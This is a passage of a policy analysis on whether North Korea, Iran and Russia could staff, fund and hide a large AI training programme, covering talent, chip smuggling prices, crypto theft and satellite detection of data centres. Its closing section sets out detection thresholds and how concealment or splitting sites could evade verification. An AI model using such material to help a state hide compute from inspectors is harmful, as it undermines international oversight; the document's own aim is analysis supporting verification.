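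Meta published the team's logbook, so anyone can read what went wrong. But a new team would still have to work out whether a faulty chip or a bad setting was causing its own errors, which people learn to do mainly through practice. Sociologists call such skill, which people never fully write down, tacit knowledge. Some of it ends up in software. By 2024 Meta had automated so much of the repair work that only three of the 419 unexpected stoppages during its Llama 3.1 training needed much human effort.

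### How North Korea picks its programmers

North Korea chooses 150 to 200 children a year, some as young as 11, to study computing, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's army of world-class hackers is secret weapon* (2026), which relies on a former trainer of hackers and two other defectors. The best go to leading universities at 17, and a few of them join the military's hacking unit. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea’s hacking empire is the product of decades of elite training*, which relays a CNN report, adds that a small group went on to study in China or Russia.

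A law of February 2023 strengthened the wider system of schools for gifted children. Kang and Jeon (2024) reported for Asiapress, an outlet with informants inside North Korea, that the law also increased competition for places, which encouraged private tutoring. Teachers earned the equivalent of about five dollars a month, so many had good reason to sell lessons. Many of their pupils came from the families of officials and wealthy traders. The state may therefore be missing talented children from poorer families.

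North Korea still produces excellent students. It came fourth at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2019. In 2023 its students took the top four places in a contest run by the American company HackerEarth, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. But these contests reward individuals for solving short problems quickly, while a training run needs a large group to keep a complicated machine working for months.

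Universities have been adding AI courses for years. Kim Il Sung University set up a centre for advanced technology in 2014, and many other universities have started AI programmes since 2018, as 38 North found. State media announced more AI departments in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. No public source gives the number of graduates. Equipment is the bigger problem, since the largest system South Korean analysts have described from any North Korean paper had four old graphics cards. Contact with the outside world is also scarce. 윤 cites an estimate that fewer than 100,000 people in the country can use the global internet, and thinks most are foreign residents and members of the political elite.

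North Korea has little trouble keeping its specialists, because ordinary citizens cannot leave. Successful hackers can also receive large flats in Pyongyang and membership of the ruling party. The state has more difficulty deciding where to use them. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor in Seoul, told the Straits Times that the best students go into nuclear and cyber work. South Korean intelligence put the cyber force at about 8,400 people in 2024. A large AI programme would have to take people from hacking, which earns the state foreign currency.

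### North Korea's foreign co-authors

Hyuk Kim of 38 North used scientific papers to find out whom North Korean AI researchers work with abroad. He compiled about 800 technical terms from North Korea's official standards for AI vocabulary and the index of an AI textbook, then searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, for North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023 that contained those terms. He also corrected the names of institutions and removed South Korean institutions that Scopus had listed as North Korean.

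The search found 161 papers, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide. North Koreans had written with colleagues at 45 institutions in at least 12 countries. China was by far the most frequent partner, with about 70 papers, and several of the most active Chinese universities were in the north-east, near the border. Some Chinese partners are on an American trade blacklist for their links to China's armed forces, but 38 North found no sign that the joint AI work had a direct military use.

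These numbers could be too high or too low. The search terms include general statistical methods, so some of the papers have little to do with AI. Many of the papers with partners outside China did not directly concern AI either. But the database leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, which often carry articles related to AI.

A co-authored paper may also describe work done long before it was published. In 2017 two North Koreans published a study of motor control for industrial robots with a Chinese professor and a US-based researcher. One of the North Koreans had earned his doctorate at the professor's university. All four had published a similar paper in 2016 under the same Chinese grants, so most of the work may have been done before the UN banned such cooperation in November 2016.

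The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)* requires governments to suspend scientific cooperation with people whom North Korea officially sponsors, but the ban has wide exceptions. Medicine is exempt. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, a UN committee must approve any exception. In other fields, a government only has to determine that a project will not help the nuclear or missile programmes and notify the committee. The resolution does not name AI, so a friendly government could try to approve AI research this way. However, an earlier resolution, 2270, bars training North Koreans in advanced computer simulation and related computer science if it could help those weapons programmes.

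Joint papers are a good way to learn methods, and doctoral study abroad is better. Kim Sang-bae considers China to be North Korea's main channel for AI research and thinks exchanges of researchers could give the North access to Chinese technology with military uses. But joint papers and doctoral study would not necessarily teach North Koreans to run a large cluster. The topics 38 North describes, such as motor control and recognising printed Chinese characters, need few chips.

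### Students in Russia

Kim Kwang-hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, said in 2025 that North Korea was sending students, interns and researchers to Russia and other countries, The Moscow Times reported. He added that sanctions made such cooperation difficult. He gave no numbers and did not say where in Russia they were working.

Novosibirsk State University, in a Siberian science town, is one possible destination. A delegation from Kim Il Sung University visited in January 2025, and the Russian university's *Kim Il Sung University Considers Representative Office in Akademgorodok* describes plans for a permanent office there. Novosibirsk has also proposed joint papers and visiting teachers, and invited North Korean students to a mathematics workshop, according to its *NSU and Kim Il Sung University to Cooperate*. These were all plans for cooperation in science generally.

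The Russian and North Korean education ministers discussed AI in Pyongyang in October 2026, the Russian news agency Interfax reported. North Korean state media described only one agreement, for a Russian education centre at a teacher-training university, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea, Russia discuss ways to expand exchanges in education* (2026).

Visa statistics cannot be used to count the North Koreans who actually study in Russia. Russia issued 35,800 student visas to North Koreans in 2025, according to Kurir's Serbian news report *RUSIJA ANGAŽOVALA JOŠ 25.000 SEVERNOKOREJACA*. International sanctions monitors found that many of the visa holders were labourers whom the two governments had registered as students to get around a UN ban on hiring them.

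Even real students might not get the experience with large AI clusters that North Korea lacks. A good mathematics course would prepare them to read AI research, but the largest known Russian clusters belong to Yandex and Sber. An internship at either company would be much more useful, but there is no public evidence that either has taken on North Koreans.

### Iran's academics and emigrants

Iran has many more researchers. It ranks 15th in the world for AI publications, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). The papers have had less influence than that rank suggests. Recorded Future's *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025) cites an Iranian study of papers published between 1978 and 2022, which found that a fifth had no citations and most had between one and five.

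Iran's government wants far more specialists than it has. Its AI plan calls for training 600,000 by the Iranian year that begins in March 2031, while one of the country's best-known AI research centres claims just over 150. The state also uses many of its academics for its own projects. More than 100 professors and researchers worked on the national AI platform, and officials said 70 professors were helping to build AI assistants for ministers. Recorded Future thinks this work takes them away from more advanced research.

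Many Iranians with the right skills want to leave or already have. In a 2021 report, the Iran Migration Observatory found that 44% of graduates and half of the people working in start-ups were planning to emigrate, though many of them may have stayed. They cited censorship, unpredictable internet rules and low pay. A 2020 study by Stanford University's Iran 2040 Project estimated that about 110,000 scholars of Iranian descent were working at universities and research institutes abroad, equal to about a third of Iran's own research workforce. The estimate covers every subject, so the share in AI could be higher or lower.

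In December 2024 the government announced monthly grants of about 15 million tomans to keep doctoral students in the country. The grant was worth only about $200 at the market exchange rate of the time, and a good AI engineer could earn many times that abroad. Recorded Future values it at $3,564, which would be a generous salary, because it uses an official exchange rate. The National also blames the departures on weak demand for AI specialists at home, which grants for students would do little to change.

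Emigration has some benefits for Iran. Researchers based in America were the most frequent foreign co-authors of its AI papers, and Recorded Future thinks Iranian-Americans account for much of this contact. An Iranian university official said in 2022 that 3,000 Iranians were studying in China, where some could learn to work with larger clusters. But students who learn rare skills abroad also have the best chance of finding a job there. War makes returning even less attractive, especially to anyone the state might assign to military work. Israel said it killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in its June 2025 attacks.

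### Who left Russia, and who came back

Russia started with the strongest AI workforce of the three and lost part of it within months of invading Ukraine. The Russian Association for Electronic Communications estimated in March 2022 that 50,000 to 70,000 technical workers had already left. In December the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, roughly a tenth of the workforce at IT companies. He said 80% of them still worked for Russian companies.

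In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (2023), Johannes Wachs measured the departures independently by following software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, who had listed a location in Russia before the war. By November 2022, 11.1% of them listed another country, compared with 2.8% of developers from similar countries outside the conflict. Another 13.2% had hidden their location. The emigrants had been more active and better connected to other developers than those who stayed, so Russia may have lost more skill than the number of departures suggests.

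The Russian government responded in 2022 by offering qualified IT workers deferred military service and cheap mortgages, and later an exemption from mobilisation. Accredited IT companies paid no profit tax until the end of 2024. In 2024 Finion, a relocation company, estimated from its own clients that 40 to 45% of Russians who left in 2022 had returned. Its clients may not be typical, and the figure does not separate programmers from other emigrants. The incentives were only one reason to return, since residence permits and jobs abroad were often hard to get.

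The most damaging loss for AI may have been the fairly small group of about 1,300 employees whom Yandex's Dutch parent company kept abroad when it sold the Russian business in 2024. The parent company, now called Nebius, builds large clusters of Nvidia chips and rents them out, and in 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion. Some of the engineers who learned to run large computer systems at Yandex are therefore gaining experience with far bigger ones for Western customers.

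Russia kept enough skilled staff for Sber to train GigaChat 3, though there seems to be no public figure for how many chips Sber used. The best public record of Russian experience with a large training run comes from an earlier model, Yandex's YaLM. Yandex said in 2022 that it had trained the 100-billion-parameter model on 800 A100s for 65 days. Its biggest known machine had 1,592 A100s, so its engineers could have managed a somewhat larger run.

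### Why nuclear specialists were easier to keep

The Soviet Union housed its nuclear weapons designers in closed cities that did not appear on public maps. Residents needed permission to travel, but they had better housing and food than most Soviet citizens. Whole institutes lived together, so the designers could talk to the colleagues they needed without leaving the city.

Training people abroad and having them teach the next generation at home suits a technology that changes slowly. North Korea began sending people to train at Dubna, a Soviet nuclear research centre, after signing the centre's founding agreement in 1956, according to NTI's *Kim Il Sung University*. It tested its first bomb 50 years later. A physicist who learned about reactors in the 1960s could still teach students useful things in the 1990s.

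Nuclear work depends on tacit knowledge too. Around 2000, American laboratories found they could no longer make a secret warhead material called Fogbank, because few written records existed and most of the experts had left. The new material initially failed because modern purification removed an impurity that the earlier workers had not known mattered. A state can prevent such losses by keeping its production lines going and pairing young workers with old ones.

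AI specialists have to learn new methods as well as keep their existing skills. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the full method, but four months later DeepSeek published a way to get similar results, which other developers soon adopted. A team that lost contact with the field in early 2024 would have missed this change.

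A secret programme can still download papers, but it loses much of the informal exchange between researchers. Its staff cannot describe a failed run at a conference, and it cannot hire somebody from a competitor who has solved the same problem. Staff learn more if they can travel, but they may stay abroad or reveal secrets. North Korea can keep people by force more easily than Russia can, but it also gives them the fewest opportunities to improve.

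### Could papers and AI tools replace experts?

Published research can take a small group far. In the 1960s the American laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. After about three years they had a design that experts considered credible. They did not have to build it, which would have taken many other skills.

AI developers publish more than nuclear laboratories did, including working software. In February 2025 DeepSeek released several of the programs it used to move data between chips and keep them in use. Such releases turn some of a leading laboratory's tacit knowledge into code that anyone can run. DeepSeek also reported that it had trained V3 without ever returning to an earlier saved copy of the model, so a team that followed its design might avoid some of the problems Meta had with OPT.

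DeepSeek's staff are further evidence that a strong team does not need long experience abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of 201 of its researchers in 2025 and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. But China has many laboratories, large clusters and constant contact with foreign researchers, while Russia has much less and North Korea has nothing comparable.

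AI tools could further reduce the number of experts a programme needs. In 2024, the research organisation METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven AI research tasks. The agents scored four times as high as the humans when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the humans' advantage on longer tasks has probably shrunk. Even open-weight models, which a state can run in private, can now do many programming tasks.

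Each task in METR's test used only a handful of chips, so the results provide little evidence about managing thousands. Much of what companies know about that is in private fault records and internal software, which neither a model nor a newcomer can read. A capable AI agent could still help a small team search its logs, write repair software and learn faster from each failure, but the team would need a large cluster to encounter those failures. AI tools therefore probably reduce a closed state's need for programmers more than its need for chips. They may even increase its demand for chips, because agents that can run experiments all night will use whatever hardware is available.

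North Korea and Iran have no publicly known cluster large enough for engineers to gain experience of training on thousands of chips at home. Some of their citizens may have gained it abroad, but none are publicly known to work in a state programme. Russia is harder to judge because about 8,000 H100s arrived there from India in 2024. If a Russian organisation connected even a quarter of them, its engineers could by now have two years of this experience, but if the buyers spread the chips among banks and ministries, Russian engineers may have none.

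## What does a programme cost, and how do sanctioned states pay?

At American prices, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost about $540 million to $640 million to build. A buyer who had to get the servers on China's grey market in late 2026 might pay more than $2 billion. North Korea and Russia could afford the lower sum and perhaps the higher one, and Iran could probably have afforded the lower one before the war. Staying near the frontier is harder to afford than the first cluster, because a state has to buy several times as many chips each year.

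### The price of 10,000 H100s

Nvidia publishes no list prices for its data-centre chips, so estimates rely on resellers and consultants. Laurent (2026), in *Data Center GPU Prices*, puts a single H100 at roughly $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026 and a server with eight of them at $250,000 to $320,000. The cluster needs 1,250 servers:

1,250 × $250,000 to $320,000 ≈ $313 million to $400 million

The switches and cables that join the servers might add another 15%, or about $50 million to $60 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $14 million per megawatt of server power for the building, land, cooling and electrical equipment. The servers would draw 12.75 megawatts, so these would cost about $179 million. Epoch AI's figure for a whole data centre, including hardware, is $44 million per megawatt, or $561 million in this case, which is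 within the range of the itemised estimate. That figure is based on very large American sites, though, and a closed state might have cheaper labour but more trouble buying transformers and chillers.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. The cluster would draw 14 megawatts all year, including cooling, and use about 123 million kilowatt-hours. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Epoch AI takes as a typical American price, that would cost $10 million. At the 15 cents in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which relays an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, it would cost $18 million. Bernstein treats the cost of site staff as negligible. Researchers cost more. A team of 200, about as many people as DeepSeek credited for V3, would cost $20 million a year at $100,000 each. American companies pay their best researchers far more than that, while North Korea would pay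 its own almost nothing in foreign currency.

The largest yearly cost is replacing the hardware, at $90 million to $115 million if the servers and network last four years. Replacing a chip after every fault could add about $25 million a year. With power and salaries, the total is roughly $140 million to $180 million a year. Epoch AI's earlier model of an H100 data centre gives $138 million for a site this size, including the cost of capital but not researchers' salaries.

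Renting is much cheaper than buying for a single training run. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a market rate of $2.82 an hour for one H100. At that rate, renting 10,000 for 100 days would cost about $68 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 was also a rental price and excludes the cost of owning a cluster.

### The smuggling premium

A seller in a friendly country may charge hardly any premium. In 2024, the Indian company Shreya sent Russia 1,111 AI servers worth $300 million, or $270,000 each, an ordinary price for a server with eight H100s. Trade records may leave out commissions, but this is the best public evidence of what a closed state has paid for AI servers in bulk.

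The premium for Nvidia servers on China's grey market has grown. In July 2025 an eight-chip B200 server cost about 50% more there than in the United States, according to the Financial Times (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*). By April 2026 the newer B300 server cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, according to Reuters (published in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). Reuters's sources attributed the high Chinese price to a crackdown on smuggling, including the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder.

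By late November, sellers in China were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for an Nvidia B300 server. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, relays a Washington Post investigation that put the Chinese price at five to six times the American price. The South China Morning Post reported a similar Chinese price, but Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) calculates that it is only 2.5 to 4 times the American price. The multiples differ because the first account puts the American price at $500,000 to $600,000 and the second puts it at $770,000 to $1.2 million.

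| | American prices | Servers at 1.5 times the price | Servers at 6 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | $313–400 million | $469–600 million | $1.9–2.4 billion |
| Network | $47–60 million | $47–60 million | $47–60 million |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $179 million | $179 million | $179 million |
| Total | $540–640 million | $690–840 million | $2.1–2.6 billion |

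The last column is probably too high for H100s, because the sixfold premium applies to Nvidia's best server. But old chips have become expensive in China too. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds the usual eight chips, the buyer pays about $33,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly the American price of new H100s in a server. Used H100s sell for $6,000 to $22,000 on the open market, according to figures relayed by IntuitionLabs.

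### Keeping up with the leaders

The world's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a state that bought 10,000 H100s would need to add 23,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, 76,000 in the second and 250,000 in the third to keep its share. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so at the American price in April 2026 it costs around $30,000 per H100-equivalent. The extra chips would cost about $700 million, then $2.3 billion, then $7.5 billion, excluding any smuggling premium or new buildings. Better chips should reduce these sums somewhat, though the American price of a B300 server rose by about a tenth between late 2025 and April 2026.

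The leading companies spend on this scale. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater data centre alone to cost more than $100 billion, over 150 times as much as the 10,000-chip cluster. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of American economic output in the first quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of more than $400 billion. South Korea's central bank has valued North Korea's economy at roughly $30 billion. The same share of that would be about $420 million, less than the cluster would cost even at American prices.

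### North Korea's thefts and overseas workers

Those figures for the North Korean economy leave out most of what the state's hackers steal. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI (2025). Their total for the year was just over $2 billion. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea likely stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency last year* (2026) attributes similar totals to an American official and to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. At American prices, building the cluster would have cost between a quarter and a third of the year's total.

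The thefts of 2026 were much larger. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts them at $7.4 billion by 30 October, including $6.36 billion taken from the exchange Binance on 29 October. The FBI blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also named in the Bybit case. Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) reported that President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea", but he gave no reason for his doubt. The Justice Department has since gone to court on the basis that the hackers were North Korean.

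North Korea cannot spend everything it stole. By late November the American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion of the Binance money, according to a Justice Department statement in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. TRM Labs found that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze. They would have to launder that through exchanges and brokers, some of which would refuse it, and the rest would charge a fee. The FBI published 628 addresses linked to the theft so that exchanges could block them, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Half of the $2.4 billion would still buy the cluster at about twice the American price for servers.

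Workers abroad provide a steadier income. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which 11 governments set up after Russia ended the UN Panel of Experts, estimates in *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) that labourers in at least 17 countries earned the North Korean state $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and that the state takes 80 to 90% of their wages. The range is wide because the number of workers could be anywhere from 35,600 to 101,280. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's estimate of nearly half a billion euros is in the lower part of that range.

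The most valuable of these workers are programmers. An American official told a UN meeting that North Korea had 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers in China and 150 to 300 in Russia. MSMT says they can earn up to $10,000 a month. If all 1,800 earned that much, they would bring in $216 million a year, including the share they keep. The real figure for those two countries is probably well below this, since few people earn the maximum, but North Korea also has IT workers elsewhere. The Estonian service thinks there are several thousand worldwide, earning hundreds of millions of euros.

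These sources link the money to nuclear weapons, missiles and the general upkeep of the regime, and none reports that North Korea has spent it on AI hardware. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025), which covers an earlier report by the monitoring team, describes officials using stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) in deals involving military equipment and copper. The thefts show that North Korea could pay for a cluster if it found a seller and gave up other purchases.

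### Iran's grants and loans

Iran's published AI budget for 2025 was probably $115.6 million. The National Development Fund, which saves part of the country's oil income, was to provide $15.6 million in grants to universities and research centres and $100 million in loans for projects, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (2025), which cites Iranian state television. Another reported figure, over $215 million, is higher by almost exactly the amount of the loans. It probably counts the loans twice, though it could include a separate programme.

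Borrowers have to repay the $100 million in loans, so it suits companies that expect to sell something better than a large research cluster with no customers. The grants alone would buy about 400 to 500 H100s at American prices. The whole $115.6 million would cover about a fifth of the cost of the 10,000-chip cluster. These sums are allocations, and Iran has not shown how much it paid out or what the recipients bought.

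War has since made the plans harder to carry out. The American blockade reduces the oil income that goes into the Fund, while the government has to repair bombed facilities and replace weapons. Its damaged AI platform now competes with those repairs for money. Iran may also have a secret military AI budget, but it can't be estimated from the civilian figures.

### Russia's budget and its banks

Russia's state AI programme has been modest. The government planned to spend about 25 to 30 billion roubles on its federal AI project between 2021 and 2024, roughly $350 million to $400 million at the time. Spread over four years and many universities and grants, that money would not have paid for a 10,000-chip cluster.

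Sber can afford much more. It made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles, or $17 billion, in 2024, so the cluster would cost 3 to 4% of that at American prices. It also has a commercial reason to buy chips, since AI can help it assess loans and answer customers. But Sber normally pays out half its profit as dividends, and half of those go to the state, so spending on chips leaves the government with slightly less money for the war.

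The war is expensive enough for this to matter. Russia's 2025 budget set aside 13.5 trillion roubles for defence, over 200 times the cost of the cluster. High interest rates also discouraged long-term investment. To contain wartime inflation, the central bank kept its main rate at 21% from October 2024 to June 2025. At that rate, a company that borrowed $600 million to build a cluster would owe $126 million a year in interest, more than it would set aside to replace the hardware. A state bank can avoid the loan by using its own profits, but it gives up what it could have earned by lending that money.

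State banks also help Russian importers pay foreign suppliers. RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine* describes A7A5, a digital token that Promsvyazbank reportedly backs with rouble deposits. Buyers can exchange it for dollar-linked tokens without using a Western bank. RUSI reports about $93 billion in A7A5 transactions, but these cover all kinds of business, and the restricted goods it discusses are weapons parts. Importers could buy AI servers in a similar way, though RUSI reports no such purchase.

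### What political priority can buy

A government that puts AI first can provide most of what a cluster needs from inside the country. It can take over a building, assign soldiers to construction and order universities to release their best graduates. Even North Korea could supply the electricity. It generates around 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to South Korean statistics, and the cluster would use about half a percent of that. Homes and factories would have less power, but the government has accepted greater hardship to build its weapons.

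These powers apply to the cheaper part of the project. Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the cost at American prices and over 90% at the highest Chinese prices, and nearly all of that must be paid in money that foreign sellers accept. North Korea can order a factory to make missile casings and pay the workers in its own currency, but it has no factory that can make an H100.

A buyer with dollars may still find no servers for sale. A reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" through his channels, whether to buy or rent. An order for 1,250 servers would push the price up further. But according to a Goldman Sachs note cited in Freedom Bunker, used B300s had become unusually plentiful outside China after the American rule of November 2026, as data-centre operators in Southeast Asia sold equipment to reduce their risks.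 A closed state with a trusted buyer there might pay a much smaller premium for a while.

One seller in the Washington Post's investigation claimed to have Russian and Iranian clients. The claim matters because there is so little other evidence about Iran, but traders have an incentive to boast, and the claim does not show how many chips any such clients bought.

### Missiles, drones or chips?

The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean state institute, estimated in 2022 that a short-range ballistic missile costs North Korea $3 million to $5 million. For the price of the cluster at American rates, it could make 110 to 210 of them. Common estimates put the cost of Russia's Iranian-designed attack drones at $20,000 to $50,000 each, so the same money would buy at least 11,000. Generals know roughly what a thousand drones will do to a city's air defences, but nobody can predict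 how much an army would gain from a language model slightly worse than a free Chinese one.

The comparison somewhat overstates the trade-off, because missiles and drones mostly use domestic labour and cheap parts, while the cluster would use up scarce foreign currency. A state could afford a cluster without closing a missile factory, but still have to give up imported machine tools or specialty metals that the factory needs.

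Small AI systems hardly compete with weapons for funding. The Nvidia module in Russia's V2U drone costs hundreds of dollars and pays for itself immediately if it helps more drones hit their targets. Iran has labelled much of its military equipment as AI, including more than 2,600 items that state media credited to the Revolutionary Guards' navy, so some of its AI spending may be weapons spending.

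Hacking could also justify some AI spending. North Korean hackers stole more than $400 million in 18 months in a campaign that used deepfake videos and fake online meetings, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). If better AI raised North Korea's 2025 thefts by a tenth, the extra $200 million would exceed the yearly cost of the 10,000-chip cluster at American prices. But the hackers can already get most of that help from foreign chatbots or an open-weight model on a few servers. It would therefore be much easier to justify buying 50 servers for hacking than the 1,250 in the full cluster.

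## Could a large AI programme be kept secret?

A state that managed to buy 1,250 AI servers would have to install and run them without foreign governments noticing. Outsiders would probably find a cluster of that size unless the state tried to hide it, in which case they might miss it. A frontier programme would need clusters many times larger, which would be much harder to hide, especially in a country with as little electricity as North Korea.

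Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is a good target for regulation because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". This is a fair description of the largest data centres, but later work has found it much less accurate for smaller sites.

### What could reveal a large cluster?

Purchases are often the first clue. An order for 1,250 servers creates records at distributors, shippers and customs offices, and some of these may become public, as they did when an Indian company sent servers to Russia. Investigators can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap does not prove smuggling, since countries may classify goods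 differently, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

Construction is the next opportunity to detect a secret programme. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from plan to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. During that time, satellites can photograph the cleared ground, the foundations and the steel frame. Analysts may be able to estimate from the foundations how many rows of servers the hall will hold. In April 2025, the developer of a large data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said its steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

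Once the roof is on, analysts have to judge the site by the equipment around it, such as substations, backup generators and cooling units. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis to estimate that it drew 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. Satellite images cannot show how many chips are inside or what kind. The Federation of American Scientists also considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. The sites it studied were at least 50 to 100 megawatts, several times the size of a 10,000-chip cluster.

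A busy cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use far less at night. But metal smelters, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady load is only a reason to look more closely. To see the load, outsiders would need the power company's records, which a closed state would not share. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and infrared sensors may detect some of it. Analysts watching North Korea's main nuclear site at Yongbyon have treated melted snow on a roof as a sign that the building was in use.

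Intercepted communications are more likely to expose the people working on the programme than its computers. The data that chips exchange during training stays inside the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the site's traffic with the outside world as modest and intermittent. Sensors that pick up noise or vibration from the cooling equipment have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a whole country.

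A programme also needs researchers, technicians, builders and buyers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work as three separate ways to catch a violation. It cautions that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A programme's silence can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

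Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much physical presence. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Outsiders could easily miss a small group testing ideas on that scale, but would have a better chance of noticing when the group tried those ideas on a large model.

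### The 10-megawatt threshold

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten gave a detection threshold of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, for sites that nobody deliberately hides. Below that threshold, the cooling equipment that reveals a data centre starts to look ordinary.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
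| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not unusual |

A building of only about 2,000 square metres can house 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious.

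The threshold rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that. The largest it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the real limit of detection could be considerably lower than 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and methods than Clymer had.

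Better chips are making the threshold less reassuring, because a state with access to them could fit more computing into a site too small for outsiders to notice. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200s draws up to 14.3 kilowatts and is nominally as fast as about 18 H100s. Around 550 of these servers would provide the equivalent of 10,000 H100s while drawing about 8 megawatts before cooling, compared with nearly 13 megawatts for the H100 servers.

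Deliberate hiding makes detection less reliable for sites of every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger ones to be hard to hide. They say researchers have barely studied active concealment, so this range is very uncertain.

A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would amount to a serious programme. Running at 40% of peak speed, it could match Grok 4's estimated training compute in about five months. But if the largest training runs kept growing at their recent rate, the site would need about two years to match one from mid-2026, and by then the leading developers would be using even more compute.

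Spreading the training over many smaller sites would weaken detection further, although the state would still have to obtain all the chips.

### Enrichment plants and nuclear tests

A 10,000-chip cluster uses far more electricity than a small enrichment plant. Producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. If each unit takes 200 kilowatt-hours, a plausible figure for older centrifuges, a plant that makes one bomb's worth a year needs:

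5,000 × 200 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 114 kilowatts

The AI cluster would need about 120 times as much power as an enrichment plant. Outsiders have often found enrichment plants late and rarely through their power use, which is consistent with this lower demand. An Iranian exile group exposed the plant at Natanz in August 2002, when it was still under construction. North Korea installed some 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched places in the world, and foreign experts learned how far the work had progressed when their hosts took them inside in 2010.

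But nuclear work leaves radioactive traces that are very hard to remove. In 2003 inspectors wiped surfaces in Iran and found particles of highly enriched uranium, most of which they later linked to second-hand Pakistani equipment. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria cleared away the ruins. Inspectors still found uranium particles at the site the following year.

Training a model leaves no comparable traces in the air or soil. An inspector who entered a data centre would see machines that could have been used for something harmless, and would need access to the computers and their records to find out more. If the state had already removed the chips, the inspector might learn very little from the building.

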